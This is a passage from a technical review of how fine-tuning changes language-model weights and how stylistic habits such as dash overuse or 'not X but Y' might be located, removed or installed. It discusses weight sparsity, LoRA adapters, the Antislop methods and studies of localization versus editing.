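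These figures depend on what counts as unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues ignored differences of up to 0.00001. Near a weight of 0.001, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.0000076 apart, so a weight could move to the next stored value and still count as unchanged. *The Path Not Taken* used a tolerance that scales with the size of each weight and found that 36 to 92 per cent of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, against 0.6 to 18.8 per cent after supervised fine-tuning. By this measure, reinforcement learning still changed a smaller share of the weights than supervised fine-tuning did, but in some models it changed most of them.

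Rounding hides many more changes during training. According to *AuroraRL* (2026), most weights in Qwen3-8B are between 0.001 and 0.1 in size, and most single updates are between 0.0000001 and 0.000001. Near 0.02, bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart. A weight that starts exactly on one of these values has to move about 0.00006 before it rounds to the next, which takes about 60 updates of 0.000001 in the same direction.

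Training software usually accumulates these small updates in a 32-bit copy of the weights. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that only 0.54 per cent of the weights in such a copy stayed the same after an update in one reinforcement-learning run. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* found that about 99 per cent of weights, when rounded to bfloat16, stayed the same at each step. It also cites a finding from *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) that training entirely in 32-bit precision eliminates this sparsity.

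The precision objection is a good reason to doubt that reinforcement learning changes only a small set of weights. It matters less for swapping weights between two released models. If both models run on bfloat16 weights, a weight with the same stored value in both can't contribute to the difference in their behaviour, even if training slightly changed its 32-bit copy.

The training algorithm may not be the main cause of sparsity either. Mukherjee and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on answers the model itself had generated left 91.2 per cent of weights unchanged in one case, while DPO on unfamiliar text left less than 8 per cent unchanged. They conclude that updates are sparse when the training text resembles what the model would already write. In *The Path Not Taken*, raising the learning rate removed most of the sparsity. Public models differ in both training text and learning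 rate, so comparing them can't separate the two causes.

A sparse change can still affect nearly every neuron, whatever causes the sparsity. In Llama-3.1-8B each neuron has 12,288 weights. If tuning changed only 0.1 per cent of them, scattered at random, the average neuron would have about 12 changed weights, and only about two of the model's 459,000 neurons would have none. Real changes are not spread this evenly, but Mukherjee and colleagues found them in nearly every matrix, and usually in far more than 0.1 per cent of the weights.

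A sparse update includes everything the model learned in that stage of training, from mathematics to punctuation, so it does not correspond to one habit. The starting model also partly determines which weights change. Mukherjee and colleagues compared DPO with PRIME, another reinforcement-learning method, using different data and random seeds. Of the weights that DPO changed, 59 per cent also changed under PRIME, compared with the 23 per cent expected by chance. An experimenter who finds a heavily changed neuron in a model that uses dashes should therefore check whether the same neuron changes when the model learns something else.

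### Why equal-sized sets of weights can differ

In *Not How Many, But Which*, Sehanobish and Lovering (2026) tested whether it matters which weights are trained. They used LoRA adapters, froze the A matrix and trained only a fixed number of entries in B, chosen either at random or for having the largest average gradient over a few examples.

Random and selected entries gave similar results in most of their supervised fine-tuning tests. After training on general instructions, Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 61.6 per cent on seven benchmarks with random entries and 61.9 per cent with selected ones. A difficult science test may be an exception, but their text reports a lead of about ten points for the selected entries while their table shows about two.

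Under GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, the choice of entries could determine whether the model learned at all. The same base model initially scored 9.5 per cent on a set of school mathematics problems. Training 10,000 random entries raised its score to only 9.8 per cent, while training 10,000 selected entries raised it to 64.2 per cent, slightly above the 62.8 per cent reached with a full adapter. The gap between random and selected entries was much smaller in models that had already been instruction-tuned.

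Sehanobish and Lovering attribute this to how consistently the gradients point in the same direction between steps. A weight that receives 100 updates of size 1 moves by 100 if they all have the same sign, but typically by only about 10 if their signs are random. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the average cosine similarity between gradients was 0.76 in supervised fine-tuning and 0.04 under GRPO. Under GRPO, the updates to most weights therefore largely cancelled, and only a few weights moved consistently.

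Their experiment tests only where a model can learn something. In supervised fine-tuning, many different sets of weights could learn the same task almost equally well, so a newly trained adapter that produces dashes doesn't show that the original dash habit depends on the same weights. A graft is better evidence of where the model learned the habit because it uses the values that the original training produced.

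### An experiment that would isolate a dash habit

None of these studies isolates a stylistic habit. Panigrahi and colleagues grafted classification skills, Sun and colleagues studied formats that users requested, and the work on sparsity counted all the changes from a training stage together. Sehanobish and Lovering mainly tested general benchmarks and mathematics.

To isolate a dash habit, an experimenter could train two models from the same starting point on the same preference pairs, except that one model's chosen answers have dashes where the other's have commas. Everything else would stay the same, including the order of the examples, the learning rate and the random seed. If only one of the models overuses dashes, the difference between their weights isolates the habit much better than the difference between a base model and a chat model. Both models can also use the chat format, so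 the experimenter can give them identical prompts.

The experimenter would keep the weights in 32-bit precision and first check that copying the whole weight difference transfers the habit. They could then estimate each neuron's importance by multiplying its weight changes by the gradient of the gap between the dash's and comma's logits, and copy progressively smaller parts of the weight difference. The table shows what it would mean if a part passed both the graft and its reverse.

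| Part of the weight difference | What success would suggest |
|---|---|
| One neuron's gate, up and output vectors | Training wrote most of the habit into one neuron |
| The vectors of a few neurons | A small group carries the change |
| Attention weights only | MLP neurons that favour dashes are responding to changed input |
| A rank-1 part of one matrix's difference | The change is compact, but not confined to a few neurons |
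| A few thousand scattered weights | The change is sparse, but has no simple description in neurons |
| Nothing much smaller than the whole | The change is diffuse |

Each part needs random controls of equal size and norm. To control for a learned mask, the experimenter should also train a third model on the comma version with a different random seed. Its weights will differ from those of the first comma model for reasons unrelated to dashes, so if a mask learned from that difference adds just as many dashes, the search is creating the habit. The experimenter should select the parts on one set of topics, count dashes on others, and repeat the whole procedure with several seeds to see whether the same neurons recur.

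Replacing commas with dashes in the training data produces an artificially pure habit, which the model might learn differently from one that arises by accident in ordinary training. The experimenter should therefore also try the method on a public model with checkpoints from before and after DPO.

Tülu 3 is a candidate for weight swapping because Peng and colleagues found that its use of the Mandarin "not X, but Y" rose after DPO. But the increase was only about 0.15 uses per 10,000 characters, so a model would have to generate nearly 7 million characters to produce 100 extra uses. It would be more practical to screen the grafts by comparing the probabilities they assign to matched passages with and without the construction, then generate text only with the best ones.

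## Removing or installing a habit with a small edit

An engineer who only wants a model to use fewer dashes can ignore what fine-tuning changed and train a small new weight change to reduce them. Such edits have produced some of the clearest results on real stylistic habits, but they are easy to mistake for evidence about where in the network a habit is located.

### An adapter that removes "not X but Y"

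Boggia trained LoRA adapters to stop a model overusing "not X but Y" in Italian. The training data were pairs of passages with the same content, one written with the construction and one in plain statements.

The first attempt used DPO on 570 pairs. Training raised the probability of the plain passage relative to the emphatic one in each pair, but on new prompts the model's use of the construction rose from 60.3 to 68.9 per 10,000 words. DPO can fail in this way because its loss depends only on how training changes the gap between the two passages' log-probabilities. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the plain passage by 1 and that of the emphatic passage by 5. With β at 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.51, although the model is now less likely to write either passage. It may instead write other passages that contain the construction just as often.

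The second attempt used supervised fine-tuning on the plain passages alone. Boggia trained a rank-32 adapter for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 797 pairs for three epochs, and the rate fell from 75.4 to 1.7 per 10,000 words. The training method probably explains much of the improvement, but the second attempt also used more pairs and doubled the adapter's rank, so the comparison doesn't isolate the method's effect.

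The adapter removed too many uses of the construction, which human writers use about 14 times per 10,000 words in Italian speeches and 12 times in arguments, though the figure for arguments comes from a single author. Boggia therefore ran the adapter at partial strength, so that each adapted layer used W₀ + αBA with α between 0 and 1. The table gives the rate per 10,000 words.

| Strength (α) | Speeches | Promotional text | Arguments | Average |
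|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.5 | 68.5 | 51.3 | 61.4 |
| 0.25 | 33.3 | 96.0 | 38.2 | 55.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.0 | 32.7 | 37.5 | 23.4 |
| 0.75 | 0.0 | 7.7 | 12.3 | 6.7 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 0.0 | 4.7 |

At three-quarters strength, the model used the construction in arguments about as often as people do. In speeches, it passed the human rate between a quarter and half strength, so no single setting matches the human rate in every genre.

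In promotional text, the rate rose to 96.0 with the adapter at a quarter strength before it fell. Boggia takes this as a sign that a partly applied adapter can disturb a genre before it corrects it. That is possible, because the response of later layers to the adapter's output may not grow in proportion to α. But each genre's figure comes from only twelve texts. If they averaged 300 words, the rise would be from about 25 instances to 35, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in five. The increase after DPO, from 60.3 to 68.9, is just as doubtful. Qwen without any adapter differed by more than that between two evaluations with different prompts and sample sizes, scoring 75.4 in one and 61.4 in the other.

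These are pilot results without significance tests, though a fall from 75.4 to 1.7 is too large to dismiss as noise. Nobody measured whether the adapter changed the content of the texts, which is a bigger weakness, but Boggia read some of them and found them coherent and on topic. The detector would also miss the same contrast if the model phrased it differently.

The adapter is small only by some measures. Its file is about 250 megabytes, or roughly 60 million parameters at four bytes each. About 5,000 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B have that many parameters in total.

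### Training against a list of overused phrases

*Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that automatically finds a model's overused phrases and then trains the model to avoid them. The system has the model write 2,000 pieces of creative writing, then divides the frequency of each word, two-word sequence and three-word sequence by its frequency in human text. In Gemma 3 12B, the name "Elara" was 85,513 times as common as in human writing. The most overused items go on a list of banned patterns, which in one case contained 1,000 words and 500 sequences of each length. The study compared tuned models with human text and not with their base models, so these habits may not all come from fine-tuning.

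The first tool is a sampler that changes no weights. When a banned phrase appears, the sampler goes back to the phrase's first token, lowers its probability and chooses again. At one setting it divides the probability by 100, so a token with a probability of 0.99 falls to about 0.01. The model can still choose that token if it has no plausible alternative, for example "tapestry" in an essay about tapestries. The strictest setting removed every banned phrase, but the backtracking cut generation speed by 69 to 96 per cent.

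The second tool trains the suppression into the weights. Each training example is an unfinished text that stops just before a banned phrase. If a story has reached "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected token is "Elara", and the chosen tokens are other names that the model considered plausible. For each chosen token, the main part of the loss is

w × log(1 + e^(m − Δ))

where Δ is the chosen token's logit minus the rejected token's, and m is the lead that training aims for. The weight w is (m − Δ)/m, limited to the range from 0 to 1. With m at 2, a chosen token that trails by 1 has the full weight, one that leads by 1 has a weight of one half, and one that leads by 2 has none, so training stops pushing it. Two further terms penalise changes to the logits. The chosen and rejected tokens can move a certain distance before the penalty applies, while any movement by other tokens incurs a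 penalty at once.

Paech and colleagues call this method final token preference optimization, or FTPO. They compared it with DPO on Gemma 3 12B, using the same examples for both. Language models judged the writing quality. The diversity score measures variety of vocabulary, and the original model's score is set to 100.

| Version | Fall in banned phrases | Quality, short texts | Quality, long stories | Diversity |
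|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 |
| FTPO, 2,000 phrases | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 |
| DPO, 2,000 phrases | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 |
| FTPO, 8,000 phrases | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 |
| DPO, 8,000 phrases | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 |

FTPO clearly did better than DPO at these settings. Its loss of quality was sometimes larger than the less than 1 per cent given in the paper's summary, since the version trained on 2,000 phrases scored 7 per cent lower on long stories. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 reduced DPO's loss of quality to under 1 per cent, but DPO then removed only about 75 per cent of the banned phrases, against 94 per cent for FTPO on the same data. Banning the first token of each phrase was far worse than either method, with a quality score of 28 for the longest list.

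No human readers scored the texts. Language models used as judges may favour the same habits that an edit is meant to remove, so they could give a successful edit a lower score. Peng and colleagues found that one such judge favoured the Mandarin "not X, but Y" even where the context gave no reason for it.

Paech and colleagues used the sampler, rather than the trained edit, to eliminate "it's not X, it's Y" from Qwen3-4B's output. The trained edit targeted words and short phrases. Its method suits a name like "Elara" because the model will almost always complete the name after producing its first token, whereas "not" can appear without a contrast following it.

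### Inside an adapter that installs a style

Adapters can also install a style, and their effects on a model's activations may show whether the style depends on a few parts. There is little published work on this. Blackwell's *The Pattern Holds*, a post on a personal blog, analyzes one adapter trained on Marcus Aurelius and another trained on twelve styles of advertising. It uses sparse autoencoders to split the activations into features, then patches features to measure their effect.

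The adapter trained on Marcus Aurelius mostly changed how active existing features were. In layer 22 of the 28-layer model, only 15 of 286 active features were active only with the adapter, and patching 13 of those 15 individually did almost nothing. Groups of features that tend to be active together had larger effects. In layer 16, the largest effect of any single adapter-specific feature was 0.207, while a group of 81 shared features had an effect of 1.449.

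Blackwell concludes that the group is the right unit of analysis. This fits the evidence from other behaviours, but comparing a group of 81 features with a single feature doesn't establish it, because the group will usually have a larger effect even if the individual effects simply add up. The group's effect is about 0.018 per feature. Random groups of 81 features would be a fairer comparison. The figures for the group and the single feature are also each the largest effect on any one passage, which can be far from typical. For the largest group of shared features in the advertising adapter, the peak effect was 0.65 and the average was 0.006.

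The advertising adapter seemed to divide styles by register. One group of features was active on warm, narrative styles such as Southern hospitality and Hollywood glamour, and another on formal ones such as legal text and luxury copy. The groups overlapped heavily, with the shared features scoring 0.061 on a scale where 1 means perfect separation and values near 0 mean overlap. Eight of the features that appeared only with the adapter were active on all 100 passages of children's advertising, but another eleven adapter-specific features were active together and had almost no effect on the output. The autoencoder had 12,000 features but only 2,400 training examples, which makes it easy for features to reflect individual passages instead of general patterns. However, Blackwell checked some results on text the adapter had not seen.

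An adapter's effect can be measured more directly because the original weights stay frozen. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth, 2026) subtracts the original model's activations from the adapted model's to isolate what the adapter adds. When both versions of a layer receive the same input x, the difference is the adapter's output, BAx. In later layers, the difference also includes the effects of changes in earlier layers. The preprint studies adapters in general, not style, but an experimenter could use the method on Boggia's adapter to see whether it acts mainly where "not X but Y" would begin or throughout the text.

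### Why a successful edit doesn't locate a habit

A small edit can remove a habit by adding something that cancels the mechanism behind it, so the edit's success doesn't show that the habit was stored in the part that was edited. In the earlier example, a neuron added 1.2 to the dash's logit and raised its probability from 3.2 to 10 per cent. An adapter in a later layer could subtract 1.2 at the same positions. The dash rate would fall exactly as if the neuron were gone, even though the neuron would still be active and adding 1.2.

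For one of the edits in *Antislop*, Paech and colleagues trained only the unembedding matrix of Llama 3.3 70B, because the model proved easy to damage. This removed 66 per cent of the banned phrases. The edit left every neuron's activation on a given text unchanged, because the unembedding matrix comes after all the neurons.

The same reasoning applies to installing a habit, which is why a graft is better evidence than a newly trained adapter.

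In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested how a fact's location in a model relates to editing that fact. They first used causal tracing to estimate where GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter base model, carries each of 652 facts. The method adds noise to the subject of a sentence so the model no longer completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle". It then restores the original activations a few layers at a time and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns.

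They then used ROME, which makes a rank-1 change to one MLP layer, to replace each fact with a false one. The causal tracing results did little to predict where these edits would work best. In most layers, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was close to zero, and in layer 6, ROME's usual target, it was −0.13. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

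ROME's average success in changing facts was above 96 per cent in every layer tested except the last, which left little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning of one or five layers, and other goals, including erasing a fact, the closest of their tests to removing a habit. Causal tracing still explained at most an extra 3.2 per cent of the variation. They suggest that because information builds up across layers, an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. They still see value in causal tracing, but for a different question from where best to intervene.

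Later work mostly supports Hase and colleagues. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris to layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on how the sentence was worded. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.98 between tracing results and editing success in LLaDA, but only 0.33 in Dream. Both models fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The 0.98 correlation doesn't contradict the earlier study because it compares layers with one another, whereas Hase and colleagues also asked whether tracing predicts which facts are easiest to edit within a layer.

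Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested the usual control, which is to compare an edit with the same edit at random parts of the model. They wanted to make Alpaca-7B, a fine-tuned model, answer questions more truthfully. They used a classifier to choose the 16 of its 1,024 attention heads that best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a simple truthfulness direction at those heads worked much better than adding it at 16 random heads, which looks like good evidence that the chosen heads are special.

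The difference disappeared when the researchers trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, using a rank-1 LoRA that could write only through those heads. At random heads, the edit was often as effective as at the chosen heads, and about as effective as an adapter that could use every head. They then tried 24 single heads picked at random, and five worked equally well. None of the five stood out on the classifier's test.

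These edits were less local than they sound, because each could write through only one head but its strength at each position depended on the output of every head in that layer. The study also covered only one model, and it tested truthfulness rather than style. Even so, it exposes a weakness in the random controls that researchers use for neurons. A crude intervention might fail at random neurons only because it is poorly suited to them. An experimenter who trains an edit on twelve candidate dash neurons should therefore also train one on each of many random groups, with the same data and number of training steps. If the edits to random groups work as well, the successful edit would not be evidence that the candidates are special.

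Locating a mechanism can still make edits more durable. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) edited facts in three models with between 7 and 9 billion parameters. They agree that causal tracing and similar methods are poor guides, since edits at the places those methods identified often did no better than updating the whole model. But when they edited the MLP layers that look up facts about the subject, which later parts of the model turn into an answer, the edits held up better against changes to the question's format and attempts to teach the model the old answer again. For athletes, they found these layers by training classifiers to read the athlete's sport from the activations and noting where accuracy rose quickly.

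This suggests changing a stylistic habit by editing the parts of the model that start it rather than those that finally raise a token's score. Sun and colleagues found both early neurons and later heads involved in the capital-letters task, so the distinction may apply to style as well. *Antislop* instead trained at most the last five layers and the unembedding matrix, to limit disturbance to the model. This left in place whatever earlier layers contribute to the overused phrases.

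### Telling removal from masking

A low rate after an edit does not prove that the habit is gone. Boggia also gave three Claude models a one-line instruction to avoid "not X but Y", which cut its use by 72 per cent in speeches and 70 per cent in arguments. The two larger models stopped using it. An instruction changes no weights, so the rate can fall to zero while the mechanism behind the habit remains intact.

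One way to look for such a mechanism is to retrain the edited model briefly on texts that contain the habit and record how quickly the habit returns. Any language model can learn to use dashes, so the experimenter also has to retrain a similar model that never had the habit, such as the comma-trained twin in the experiment proposed earlier. If, for example, the edited model returns to its old dash rate after 20 examples and the twin needs 400 to reach the same rate, the edit probably left most of the mechanism in place. If both need about 400, the edit may have removed it.

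Guo and colleagues ran a stricter version of this test on facts. They retrained an edited model on half of the facts it was supposed to have lost and tested it on the other half. Learning one athlete's sport doesn't reveal another's, so if the untrained half came back, the model must still have held that information. The test is harder to apply to dashes, because training on some essays with dashes would teach the model to use them in others. It would work much better for a list of banned phrases. The experimenter could retrain the model on texts that contain half the phrases and count how often it uses the other half, since "Elara" gives no direct clue to "voice barely above a whisper". Retraining a second model on fiction without any of the phrases would show how much of the recovery comes from fiction in general.

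An edit that removes a habit should also be tested for rephrased forms of it. A model that no longer writes "This is not a course but a journey" might write "This is less a course than a journey". For dashes, the experimenter should also count colons, brackets and double hyphens. Readers who don't know which model wrote each text should mark the sentences that make the same rhetorical move. If the total across all forms hardly changes, the edit has only changed the wording. Druck found that GPT-6 Astra uses few dashes but many phrases such as "rather than". Counting only one form would miss the other, although nobody has shown that the phrases replaced the dashes.

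The edit also needs testing in genres that its training data did not cover. A model trained on speeches may learn to avoid the construction only in text that resembles a speech. Paech and colleagues got comparable results on a second set of prompts, but those prompts were also for creative writing, so the results don't show whether the edit would work in emails or reports.

Someone who edits a model to remove a stylistic habit, such as using dashes, usually still wants it to be able to write a dash when asked. Deleting a fact is different, because the deletion has failed if the model still gives the fact when asked in another way. Paech and colleagues asked their models to write stories that used a banned phrase exactly three times, and treated the ability to comply as a success. The models had mostly stopped using such phrases unasked but could still produce them on request.

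Activations can help where the text is ambiguous. The experimenter can run the original and edited models on the same passages and check whether the parts that raised the dash's logit still do so. They can also compare the adapter with the weight change from fine-tuning. An adapter that reverses some of that change should point partly in the opposite direction, while one that adds a separate correction might not. This comparison would be only suggestive, because the weight change also includes everything else the model learned in fine-tuning.

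All these tests would be easier to interpret if researchers already knew where in the model the habit was learned. *LACUNA* (2026) makes this possible for knowledge by fixing, before training begins, which weights will store it. The paper notes that checking one localisation method against another is circular, because it shows only whether the two agree. Researchers could do the same for style by allowing only a few chosen neurons to change while a model learns to overuse dashes. They could then check whether rankings find those neurons and whether an edit elsewhere leaves them untouched.
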